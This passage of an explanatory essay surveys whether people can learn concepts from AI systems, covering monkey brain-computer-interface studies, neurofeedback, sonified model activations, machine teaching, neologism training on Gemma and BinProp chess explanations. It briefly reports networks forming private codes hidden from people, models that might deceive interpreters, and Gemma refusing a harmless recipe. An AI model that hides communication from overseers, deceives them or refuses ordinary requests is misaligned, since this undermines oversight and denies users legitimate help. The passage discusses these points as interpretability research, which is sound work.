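The rule inside the repertoire swaps left and right, so the monkey can master it by producing (10, 10) where it used to produce (30, 30). Under the other new rule, no pattern on the line moves the cursor. The monkey has to make A fire faster than B, which it can't do while the same cell drives both.

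Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, did this with 85 to 91 recording sites in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys. One axis per site gives a space of about 90 dimensions, but the sites tended to rise and fall together, so the activity stayed close to a flat surface of about ten dimensions, which the researchers call the intrinsic manifold. Each day they measured this surface, let the monkey use a familiar rule, then switched to a new rule for 400 or 600 attempts.

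In 42 sessions the new rule used patterns on the surface, and the monkeys largely regained control of the cursor. In 54 sessions it needed patterns off the surface, and they improved much less. When the familiar rule came back, the monkeys were briefly clumsy after the on-surface sessions but not after the off-surface ones, another sign that they had learned little in the off-surface sessions. The researchers made sure that both kinds of rule were equally hard to use at first and required similar changes in individual neurons, so neither factor can explain the difference in learning.

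Learning over a few hours therefore seems to consist mostly of giving old patterns new meanings. The Simons Foundation's *Neural ‘Recycling’ Key to Short-Term Learning* (2018) describes a later study in which animals also repurposed existing patterns instead of creating new ones.

The repertoire of neural patterns can grow with more time. Carnegie Mellon University's *Brain changes when mastering new skills* describes a 2019 study in which Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days of practice and some coaching on a rule that their existing patterns could not satisfy. After about a week, the monkeys could control the cursor, and recordings showed new patterns that made this possible. The limit that Sadtler and colleagues found is thus partly a limit on how quickly new patterns can form.

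The order of neural activity patterns may be harder to change. In a study published in 2025, the same group showed monkeys their own neural activity and rewarded them for running a natural sequence backwards. The monkeys could not do it even after extended practice, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025). Carnegie Mellon University says that neither visual feedback nor reward helped. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, says more cautiously that such sequences cannot change rapidly. That seems the safer conclusion, because patterns outside the repertoire also looked nearly unlearnable until monkeys trained on them for a week.

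Sequences may also explain why some rules inside the repertoire are harder than others. In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani, Liu and Brunton (2026) trained artificial networks on a similar cursor task, then gave them new rules. They kept the connections within the network fixed and let only those that bring in information change. After 200 attempts, the typical network had recovered 90% of its lost performance with rules inside its repertoire and 40% with rules outside it. Success varied a lot within each group of rules, depending on how easily inputs could steer activity in the direction the rule required. If brains work the same way, learners may find some patterns hard to produce on demand even when those patterns are in their repertoire.

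It isn't certain how far this applies to perception. The monkeys had to generate patterns themselves in a brain area that controls movement, while a picture or sound imposes a pattern from outside. The laser that produced olo forced an unnatural pattern on the retina whether or not the person could have imagined it. But recognising something also requires later brain areas to respond differently to it, and those areas may be limited in much the same way as the motor cortex. Sadtler and colleagues speculate that their principle may apply to other kinds of learning and even to creativity, where new combinations of old ideas might use patterns inside the repertoire and entirely new ideas might need patterns outside it.

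### Building a category by brain-scan feedback

One experiment tried to change perception by training brain activity directly. In *Sculpting new visual categories into the human brain* (2024), Coraline Iordan and colleagues showed people abstract shapes, which some compared to petals, bulbs or butterflies. Meanwhile, a functional MRI scanner measured their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Each shape wobbled, and people had to find a state of mind that made it stop, without being told how. The wobble shrank as their brain activity came closer to a pattern the researchers had chosen in advance, which they expected to see in someone who had learned to put that shape in a particular category.

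People trained in six daily sessions, with a cash bonus for success, according to the University of Rochester's *Sculpting the brain (without chisel or scalpel)*. Afterwards, their brain responses and their judgements of the shapes were biased towards the trained categories, but not towards control categories. They were not aware of having learned any. An earlier study by Shibata and colleagues, described in *Real-Time fMRI in Neuroscience Research*, used similar feedback from the primary visual cortex. People became better at detecting one of three striped patterns without knowing which one they had been training on.

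These results matter because the learners never got a rule, a label or even a set of sorted examples. In principle, someone could learn a category this way that no teacher can describe, without ever being able to state it themselves. But the training produced a bias in judgement, which is much less than quick, reliable recognition. The shapes were also easy to see, and the researchers aimed for patterns of brain activity that ordinary learning would have produced. Since each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, the method can't show whether people produced new patterns or made more use of old ones.

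### Whether adult brains really reorganise

Studies of injury suggest a more optimistic view. After surgeons remove a monkey's finger, the patch of cortex that used to respond to it starts responding to the neighbouring fingers. That change covers only a millimetre or two, but *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm and whose entire arm area, 10 to 14 millimetres across, responded to touch on the face. Many researchers took this as evidence that adult cortex can take on new functions. If so, it could presumably take on a concept from an AI system.

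Makin and Krakauer argue that the adult brain can't give an area a new function. Part of their case concerns brain maps, which researchers draw by labelling each patch with whatever it responds to most strongly. Suppose a patch responds to the finger with a strength of 10 and to the face with a strength of 3. Researchers label the patch "finger". If the person loses the finger, the label becomes "face", even though nothing in the patch has changed.

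They reserve the word "reorganisation" for cases that meet three conditions: an area receives a new input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby affects behaviour. A study of mice that lost the patch of cortex for one whisker describes a case that falls short. The neighbouring cells that appeared to take over had responded to that whisker all along, and no new ones joined them. Their responses grew stronger only when researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the remaining one.

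The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer to explain is an experiment on newborn ferrets. Researchers redirected nerves from the eye to the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed a map of line orientations like the one in visual cortex. The ferrets used this area to detect light, and lost the ability when researchers destroyed it. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a signal is a general operation that auditory cortex performs anyway. But the test they rely on didn't require the ferrets to distinguish orientations. The orientation map suggests that they might have been able to, so the case seems more open than the paper allows. Because the ferrets were rewired as newborns, the experiment doesn't show whether adult brains can change in the same way.

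Taub, Uswatte and Mark (2014), in *The functional significance of cortical reorganization*, defend the older view. They point out that behavioural training restored monkeys' use of limbs that had lost all sensation and seemed useless, at a time when most experts thought the adult nervous system was fixed. Makin and Krakauer don't deny such recoveries, but they think training strengthens connections that were already there. For a learner, the two accounts differ mainly in the limits they imply for practice. If Makin and Krakauer are right, practice can greatly strengthen a faint response to a concept but can't create one where the brain has no suitable circuit.

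### What this predicts for an unfamiliar concept

How easily a person learns a machine-only concept depends on whether cases with high and low concept scores already produce different patterns of activity in her brain. They may do so even if she has no word for the concept. If they do, she only has to attach a new meaning to an existing difference, and should make progress within hours. That would fit how quickly people learned the retinal features.

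If the brain's responses to the two kinds of case barely differ, learning should take days or weeks, and may need training in stages. For this situation, the monkeys' week of coached practice is more encouraging than any result from the restored senses. The whisker study tentatively suggests that training should also remove easier cues, because a learner who doesn't have to depend on the concept will have no reason to strengthen a weak response.

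The outlook is worst for a concept that requires a comparison no circuit in the learner's brain makes. McKyton's patients suggest that she might come to notice a difference, slowly and with effort, without it ever standing out. MM's trouble with faces shows that years of exposure may not fix this. Most machine concepts may not be like this, though, because a healthy adult who studies pictures or game positions has a fully developed visual system, with a far richer repertoire of comparisons than that of someone seeing through new cones.

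Before any training, teachers could estimate whether learners' brains already register something related to a concept. They could show people sets of three cases and ask for the odd one out, as in the study that compared human judgements with an image network's. If differences in the cases' concept scores help to predict the answers, even slightly, the learners' brains do register something related. If they don't, the concept may still be learnable, but an afternoon of practice would be a poor test of that. Running this check on a few dozen concepts, then teaching all of them, would show whether the limits measured in the motor cortex also apply to what people can learn to see.

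## Turning a model's activations into signals a person can learn

Hardware like the north belt could also carry a neural network's activations. *Intelligence Amplification*, LessWrong's index of posts about making people smarter, lists a July 2022 question asking for "wacky, risky" methods. One answer is the most direct proposal for giving people access to a model's representations.

A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces a list of activations for each token at every layer. Under the proposal, software would compress these lists and turn them into images, sounds or vibrations, which a person would receive alongside the text. These signals would seem like noise at first, but after studying many pairs of text and signal, the person would supposedly gain a "text sense" and could infer a text's meaning from the signal alone.

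The proposer hopes she could then take in information faster than by reading, without a brain implant, and benefit from the model's processing of the text. Engineers sometimes train a small network to imitate a larger one's representations, and she thinks a person might absorb a model's superhuman abstractions in a similar way. She might also develop a feel for the model's internal states, which would help interpretability research.

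One reader replied that each network probably represents concepts in its own way, because networks start from random weights. The proposer answered that engineers already connect separately trained networks, for example by adding layers that let a language model handle images. But those layers learn from a huge number of precisely corrected examples, far more than a person could work through.

People can learn a code whose signals don't resemble what they mean, as they do when they learn to read. The bigger problem is that a learner might have to start again with every new model. Engineers could try to convert the new model's activations into the old one's format, so that similar texts kept producing similar signals. The conversion would probably lose some of the finer distinctions, because different networks agree on broad categories much better than on details.

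Diagrams of high-dimensional data can be useful, but people usually have to work out what they mean. Turning a model's activations into a signal people can learn offers more than a diagram only if practice makes understanding the signal as automatic as reading.

### Music, voices and hand postures

Nobody seems to have tested whether people can learn a language model's activations this way, although the software exists. *LLM Sonification*, by tedkyi, does almost exactly what the proposal describes with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The software runs about 1,000 varied sentences through GPT-2 and finds the 16 directions along which each layer's activations vary most. It then turns a new text into music, with a flute for the first layer, a clarinet for a middle one and strings for the last. A web page highlights each word as its notes play. tedkyi doesn't describe any test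 of what listeners learn from this.

In *Dialog*, Füllemann (2025) turned a language model's activations into bell-like sounds and harmonies in virtual reality. He tested it with users to improve the design, not to measure learning. *Sensory Representation of Neural Networks Using Sound and Color* does something similar with the output of a network that analyses brain scans, and leaves studies of how people learn the signals to future work.

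Another difficulty is that a signal can convey the network's verdict as well as its activations. *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis* describes how researchers sorted the 1,024 activations in a network's next-to-last layer into clusters and gave each cluster a pitch. They also added "alert" sounds for malignancy. A doctor who hears the difference between a dangerous mole and a harmless one may therefore be following the network's verdict without having learned to perceive its concepts.

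In the closest thing to a test, Port, Kim and Patel (2020), in *Deep Sensory Substitution*, started with a network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of 128 numbers. Lists from photographs of the same person are closer together than lists from photographs of different people. They trained a second network to turn each list into about one second of speech-like sound, while keeping the distances between sounds proportional to the distances between lists. For example, if the lists for three photographs were 0.4, 1.2 and 1.4 apart, sounds that were 80, 240 and 280 apart would preserve the pattern perfectly, because every distance is multiplied by 200.

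Participants heard three reference sounds, each made from a photograph of a different person, and matched eight more sounds to them. Their only training was a short demonstration.

| How the researchers made the sounds | People | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving distances, as measured by a rough model of hearing | 9 | 67% |
| Preserving distances between the raw sound waves | 6 | 67% |
| Without trying to preserve distances | 6 | 57% |
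| Guessing | – | 33% |

It is clear that people could hear some of what the face network had computed, but less clear that preserving distances helped, because a gap of ten points between groups this small would arise by chance about one time in five. The test was also easier than real use would be, because Port and colleagues discarded the roughly 68% of sets in which the face network itself had not separated the three people cleanly. Nobody practised, so the experiment can't show how much people would improve.

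Tóth (2019), in *Autoencoding sensory substitution*, trained a network to convert camera images into sounds from which another part of the network could redraw them. He then spent five days blindfolded, practising for about five hours in total, without having seen how the sounds corresponded to images. Afterwards he could tell five hand postures apart better than chance. In a second experiment, he identified whether a beer can or a gear was on the table 73% of the time, compared with 45% when he used sounds from a network trained on hands. He was the only participant, had designed the system, and knew what he hoped to find, so this is weak evidence about other people.

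### Choosing what to send

The builder of such a device has to choose which layer to use. In GPT-2, the activations that enter the first layer depend only on the word and its position, so tedkyi's flute mostly repeats what the reader can already see. The last layer is close to the model's prediction of the next word, which software could print instead. The layers in between are more likely to contain something new, such as the model's interpretation of an ambiguous phrase. Even there, the signal contains only what the model has computed from the text, so it is most useful where the model detects something that the reader would miss.

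The next decision is how to shorten the list. Principal component analysis, the method tedkyi used, keeps the directions with the most variation, but these aren't always the most important. Suppose one direction has a value of 10 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest. Its variance is about 0.1. A direction that fluctuates on every token with a standard deviation of 1 has a variance of 1, ten times as large, so the method ranks it higher. The compressed signal will probably leave out the rare direction, even if it represents an intention to deceive.

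A designer could instead send the scores of a few chosen concept vectors. This would keep the rare direction only if somebody had already found it, and would lose the chance that a person might notice a pattern nobody was looking for. Preserving distances, as Port and colleagues did, keeps more of the overall structure but makes the signal harder to listen to. As they gave more weight to distances, the sounds went from a clear voice to a noisy chorus to plain noise.

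Choosing which sense to use involves a similar compromise. According to Tóth, each eye has over a million nerve fibres, while hearing has about 30,000. Vision therefore suits a complicated signal better, but the person needs her eyes to read the text. Sound leaves her eyes free, but a low tone can hide a slightly higher one played at the same time, so a code that ignores such limits may contain information that nobody can hear.

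In some versions of Tóth's system, the part that redrew the image worked from the sound after it had passed through a simple model of human hearing. These versions mostly captured where the hand was and blurred the fingers. Tóth got better drawings by giving that part the sound's exact settings, and he used this version for his experiments. But exact settings can include differences too small for a person to hear, so a good drawing doesn't guarantee that a person can learn the sound.

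Finally, the learner needs feedback. Showing text and signal side by side gives her little reason to attend to the signal, because she can understand the text without it. It would be better to hide the text and have her guess which of two sentences produced the signal. Better still, she could see the text and use the signal to predict something the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the model is about to answer a question wrongly. She could improve on her usual guesses only by learning something about the model.

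### A minute per token

Even a well-designed signal has to fit the rate at which people can use information. One way to describe a model's state is with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Suppose the list has 65,536 features and 50 of them are active on each token. Since 65,536 is 2 to the power of 16, identifying one feature takes 16 bits, or 16 yes-or-no answers. Fifty features would take 800 bits in a fixed order. The order doesn't matter here, and there are 50! ways to arrange them, so the total is:

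log₂ C(65,536, 50) ≈ 800 − log₂(50!) ≈ 800 − 214 = 586 bits

Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on about 10 bits of information per second. At that rate, a person would need about a minute for each token.

| What the person identifies for each token | Bits | Time at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 active features, each at one of eight strengths | 736 | 74 seconds |
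| All 50 active features | 586 | 59 seconds |
| One feature out of 65,536 | 16 | 1.6 seconds |
| The strength of one chosen concept, on eight levels | 3 | 0.3 seconds |

At a minute per token, reading the features alone for a page of 1,000 tokens would take over 16 hours. This estimate is somewhat too high because it assumes that every set of 50 features is equally likely. In real texts some features tend to occur together, and a practised reader could guess many of them from the words. An English character would carry almost 5 bits if all letters and the space were equally common, but similar regularities reduce this to about 1 bit in ordinary text. The same proportional reduction would cut the time per token to about 12 seconds, which is still far too slow for reading.

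The estimate of 10 bits per second measures what people do. An expert typist, for example, hits about ten keys a second, which at 1 bit per character is 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister put sensory input much higher, at about a billion bits per second, because that figure counts the signals from all the cells in the eye, including many details that the person will never use or remember.

Recognising a face shows how the two figures fit together. The eye takes in a great deal of detail about light and shadow, and the brain condenses it into a name. For someone who knows 5,000 faces, the name carries about 12 bits. An overseer might similarly look at a detailed display of activations and extract a single bit, that something was wrong. The calculation therefore rules out reading a model's features token by token, but a person might still be able to recognise a pattern among them.

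Whether she could recognise it depends on how well her brain condenses the display. Two screens of television static differ in almost every pixel, but people can't tell them apart because human vision doesn't retain those differences. Hearing is limited too. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which listeners could reliably identify only about six pitches, or 2.5 bits. When tones varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could identify about 150 kinds, or 7.2 bits. Conveying 586 bits would take about 80 such tones.

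Practice can help a learner pick out patterns that at first seem meaningless, but the proposed amount of practice is optimistic. The suggested collection of text is perhaps 20 gigabytes, which would take about 26 years to read without a break at 240 words a minute. Even the north belt, which conveys only one direction, took weeks to change how the world seemed to its wearers.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

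People may not need a new code if they can learn what a part of the network responds to from its inputs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using feature maps from the image network Inception V1. Each feature map is a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture.

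Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature map and nine that activated it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly, and learned after each answer whether they were right. The reference pictures were either photographs or synthetic images that a computer had adjusted until the activation was as high or as low as possible. Researchers often use synthetic images of this kind to illustrate what a unit detects.

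| Reference pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% |
| Synthetic images | 82% |
| None | Close to 50%, the score for guessing |

People gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, people were 73% accurate when shown a single strongly activating photograph and 65% accurate when shown a single synthetic image. People who knew a lot about neural networks did no better than those who didn't. People scored slightly higher on feature maps that researchers had picked because they seemed easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

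The photographs probably worked better because they resembled the test pictures, whereas synthetic images can contain textures that never occur in photographs. This is a reason to teach concepts with real cases, as Schut and colleagues did with positions from AlphaZero's games.

The high scores for random feature maps show that people can deliberately recognize what activates a unit under easy conditions, which doesn't establish that the network had few concepts people couldn't grasp. Borowski and colleagues chose test pictures from the extremes to see how well people could possibly do. Telling a picture that activates a unit very strongly from one that hardly activates it is much easier than ranking two ordinary pictures, which are mostly what networks have to deal with. The test also included no lookalikes, so people could have chosen the right picture for a dog unit by looking for grass.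 The reference pictures stayed on the screen, so people had to compare pictures but not remember them.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel gave people a similar test with nine image networks of different designs and sizes. Neither larger networks nor more training data improved people's predictions, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the 2014 network Inception V1.

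Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then automated the test in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They used a computed measure of how similar pictures look to estimate how well people would do, and checked the estimates against people's answers. Across more than 70 million units in 835 networks, the networks that classified pictures more accurately tended to have units that were harder to interpret.

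This is discouraging for overseers, who most need to understand the strongest models. But better networks may spread each concept over more units. A concept vector could then be easy to learn even if no single unit was. A fair comparison would give people examples chosen using concept vectors from weak and strong networks and test them in the same way.

### Choosing examples for the learner

If the nine most extreme pictures all show Dalmatians, the learner can't tell whether the unit responds to dogs or to spots, so other pictures might teach her more. Machine teaching uses algorithms to choose the examples that help a learner most. Such an algorithm needs a model of the learner that predicts what she will conclude from each example.

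Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, describe a standard formula from cognitive science. If c is the concept and e is a possible example, the teacher chooses e with a probability proportional to:

P(student believes c after seeing e)^α

The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. Suppose the concept is "striped". A student who sees a zebra gives "striped" a 20% chance, because "zebra" fits better. A student who sees a striped shirt is certain the concept is "striped". With α = 1, the teacher shows the shirt 83% of the time (1 / 1.2). With α = 2, this rises to 96% (1 / 1.04).

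The formula works only if the model of the student is right. Milli and colleagues found that a teacher network and a student network trained together developed a private code, which is useless to people. The teacher could in principle convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe, as long as the student had learned to interpret it that way.

Milli and colleagues avoided this by training the student on random examples first and then training the teacher to help that fixed student. When the teacher had two points to show where a rectangle was, it now picked opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. To teach "red circle", it picked two red circles that differed in everything else, such as size and border. The researchers also tested the examples on people and concluded that the method produces lessons people can use.

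The same danger applies to the proposal for sensing activations, which includes the idea that the model could learn from the person's feedback to produce more useful signals. Since feedback from people is slow, engineers would be tempted to use a simulated learner instead. If the simulated learner adapted along with the model, the two could develop another private code.

It is safer to base the simulated learner on people's actual answers. In *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022) recorded people's answers as they learned to identify butterflies, eye diseases and artificial objects from random examples with feedback. They then trained networks to predict each person's next answer from the pictures that person had seen and the answers they had given. Networks that tracked this history predicted new learners' answers better than simpler models did. The method assumes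 that everyone sees the same visual features and differs only in how much weight they give each one. This assumption is convenient for butterflies but doubtful for a machine-only concept, because the learner may first have to discover the feature.

A teacher also needs to know which examples the learner sees as similar. For example, a learner might see eight objects as lying in a row, where the first four belong to category A and the rest to category B. She is told the category of one object from each half, and assumes that every other object belongs with the nearer example. If the examples are objects 2 and 7, she gets everything right. If they are 4 and 8, she puts object 5 in the wrong category and has to guess about object 6. A teacher who sees the objects in a different arrangement might choose 4 and 8 because they look typical to him.

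*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a grid instead of a row. Computer teachers chose one labelled example from each category for 480 people. The researchers varied how many of the teacher's labels were wrong and how closely the teacher's arrangement of the objects matched the student's, which they call representational alignment. People generally learned more from better-aligned teachers. A teacher with 40% of labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8 was about as effective as a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3.

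That comparison partly reflects the design of the task. Each person saw only one example per category, so a badly chosen example hurt learning a lot, and a teacher with many wrong labels could still happen to show correctly labelled examples. The researchers also calculated the effect of wrong labels afterwards instead of giving different labels to different people. The pattern was less clear when each category filled a column of the grid, apparently because people didn't expect categories to have that shape. In simulations, the advantage of adapting to students shrank quickly as the class grew, since one set of examples had to suit students who saw the objects differently. Sucholutsky and colleagues point out that real students also change how they represent the material as they learn.

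Before training, a person's sense of which inputs are alike probably matches the model's representations poorly for machine-only concepts. The student in Schut and colleagues' teachability filter was an earlier version of AlphaZero, which probably represented chess positions much as its teacher did, but a grandmaster may see no resemblance between two positions that lie close together in AlphaZero's activations.

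Choosing better examples can only partly solve this. In Sucholutsky and colleagues' simulations with one student, the categories always formed neat blocks on the student's grid, and only the teacher's view was scrambled. A machine-only concept may be scattered across the learner's grid, so that no single example could represent it. The learner would then need several examples from each region where the concept appears, along with similar-looking cases without it. An odd-one-out test before the lesson could help the teacher find these regions, and a second test afterwards could show whether cases of the concept had begun to look alike to the learner.

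## Explaining machine concepts in words

When the examples of a concept look unrelated to a learner, telling her what they have in common might help. She could then state the concept and use it without perceiving it. But people may have no word for a machine-only concept, so Hewitt and colleagues propose neologisms, new words that both people and models can use.

They discuss the objection that people can already describe anything with existing words. They accept that this may be true, but expect many of the descriptions to be too long to use. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat". They also concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. A new word helps most when the concept lies just beyond what the learner already knows, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev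 Vygotsky.

### Training a new word

A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. To create a word for a concept, researchers add one new embedding to the model's vocabulary. They put the word into ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. They then adjust only the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the first kind of answer than the second. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves as before when the new word is absent.

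Researchers can use such a word to convey a human concept to a model or to learn about one of the model's own concepts. Hewitt and colleagues tried the second use with Gemma, a small model from Google. Gemma answered each question several times and scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for the difference between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma wrote effusively when asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word stood for. When asked for "extremely not", it refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on the grounds that some recipes are unsafe. Gemma scored the first kind of answer 3.8 out of 5 on average and the second kind 3.2, which is a small gap. But a person who reads both kinds can see that Gemma's scores depend a lot on flowery language and not refusing, which the word "good" would have hidden.

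Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more systematically. They trained words for seven simple concepts, each on 2,100 examples, and tried them on 100 new questions. They measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour to that of the training answers:

gap closed = (result with the word − usual result) / (training result − usual result)

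For instance, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 22 would have closed half the gap.

### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers then asked Gemma to explain the new words, although its training had included no descriptions of them. They asked it for synonyms. They also asked it 12 open questions and had a stronger model summarise the answers as a description. To check whether Gemma had made up its answers, they replaced the new word in a request with the synonym or description and measured how much of the gap this closed.

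| Concept | New word | Description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the trained words, but this only shows that they change a model's behaviour. The description for wrong answers, which scored highest, specifies unhelpful replies, random strings of characters and sentences that break off. Following it certainly produces wrong answers, but a person who took it as a definition would look for gibberish and could miss a fluent, well-organised answer that was false.

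Some explanations work on models without meaning anything to people. One of Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, asking for a "tiny" answer made Gemma wrong more often. To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers would have to test whether people who are given it can sort new answers correctly.

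People had chosen all seven concepts, so none was machine-only. A further experiment came closer to a machine-only concept. It used a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. That definition is precise but gives a person little idea what to look for. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples. The experiment tested whether the word could control Gemma's answers, but not whether anyone could say what those answers had in common.

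### A model that teaches and asks questions

Kim and colleagues recommend agentic interpretability, in which a learner has a conversation with the model and can ask questions, as she couldn't with a fixed description. The model takes the initiative, keeps track of what she knows and where she is confused, and adjusts its explanations to fit. Over time she should also get better at predicting what the model will do.

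The main example is a hypothetical version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then name an unfamiliar concept, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles slightly beyond her current level, and answer her questions. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did not have any of this help.

Kim and colleagues propose a prediction test to check what a person has learned about a concept. The person sees a new input, and perhaps the model's output, and predicts the concept's value for that input and output. The researchers then compare the prediction with the true value. The concept can be familiar, such as whether the model refuses a request, or foreign, such as whether a particular neuron fires. For a concept vector, the value is the concept score, which a computer can calculate for as many new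 cases as the test needs.

This is a much better test than asking whether an explanation seems convincing, but the choice of cases matters. If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. A fair test needs about as many cases with the concept as without it, including some that only appear to have it. When researchers can't calculate f, Kim and colleagues would measure whether the person gets better at a task, for example whether a chess player's rating rises. That is weaker evidence, because a player can improve for many reasons.

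The paper acknowledges that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can form correct sentences but struggle to explain the grammar, and that a conversation may miss important behaviour. For models that might be deceptive, it suggests questioning them while altering their activations, so that a false explanation would have to fit what the researchers could see inside. Such an explanation might be hard to keep up, but the paper doesn't test the idea.

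Evaluation is also difficult because the person's replies shape the lesson, so no two conversations are alike and experiments are hard to repeat. Studies with people are also expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development, but a model could pass a lesson that would baffle a human student, as Gemini would with a lesson based on the word "lack".

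The paper is a proposal and reports no lessons with real people. It is still unknown whether conversation teaches a concept that exists only inside an AI system better than examples do.

### Finding rules for good moves

Press and Golubev applied a version of the prediction test to chess, with computers rather than people making the predictions. They asked language models to explain why the chess program Stockfish prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to include motifs, which are yes-or-no rules about a position, written as short computer programs.

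The researchers showed the language model four positions that followed from the good move and four that followed from a weaker one. They then tested its motif on 24 new positions. Eight came from the good move, eight came from the weaker one, and eight were nearby negatives, in which a later mistake loses the advantage. The motif's generalisation score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. A motif that is right about seven positions in the first group, all eight in the second and one in the third scores 12.5%.

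Most explanations relied on surface features of the board. In one case, Claude Fable 5 checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, while GPT-5.5 checked whether White had bishops on c1 and g2. Both rules fitted the eight positions the models had seen, but they scored zero because they also held in every nearby negative example.

To get better explanations, Press and Golubev developed BinProp, which builds a library of general rules before explaining any particular move. A language model proposes a rule, and a computer tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a rule if the difference is more than one percentage point and the rule doesn't overlap too much with one already in the library.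 If the two rules overlap too much, the new one replaces the old one only if it better separates winning positions from losing ones. BinProp then gives the model the results and repeats the process, 100 times in all.

To explain a move, BinProp picks up to three rules that separate winning from losing positions in general and fit the eight positions shown. A language model then turns the rules into prose. The method worked better than direct prompting for all eight models in both chess and Go. The table shows average scores for four of the models.

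| Model | Chess, direct prompting | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct prompting | Go, BinProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

These scores can't be read as ordinary accuracies, because a rule that tossed a coin for every position would average about 35%, higher than any score in the table. A coin is rarely wrong about all eight positions in a group, but a real rule often gives the same answer for many similar boards and scores close to zero when that answer is wrong. So the comparison with a coin is a little unfair to BinProp, but it does show that BinProp's typical explanation fails on at least one kind of position.

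Fifteen titled players also compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% confidence interval, 48.5% to 70.9%, includes 50%, so they may have had no real preference. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped them recognise a motif in new positions or find better moves.

BinProp's rules mostly describe things that chess players already know, such as extra material, a pair of bishops or dangerous passed pawns. This isn't surprising, because language models learned about chess largely from human writing. A few rules are stranger. One that Opus 5 proposed works out, for each side, what percentage of its possible moves would leave the moved piece in danger of capture, and counts it as an advantage if the opponent's figure is 12 or more points above the player's own. A player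 could check this at the board, but not quickly.

Press and Golubev say that their score measures whether an idea separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it matches the engine's reasoning. BinProp therefore produces words with no link to a network's activations, whereas Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from activations but couldn't put them precisely into words. Researchers could combine the two methods by scoring positions on one of AlphaZero's concept vectors, then having BinProp search for a rule that predicts those scores. The cases where the best rule failed would show how much of the concept the words had missed.

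### What mathematicians have understood

Machine concepts should be easier to explain in mathematics, because a proof has to state its ideas exactly. Many recent AI proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each step rests on definitions that people can look up, so a machine's proof is at worst an enormous new combination of known concepts. Several proofs from the autumn of 2026 show how quickly experts can understand one.

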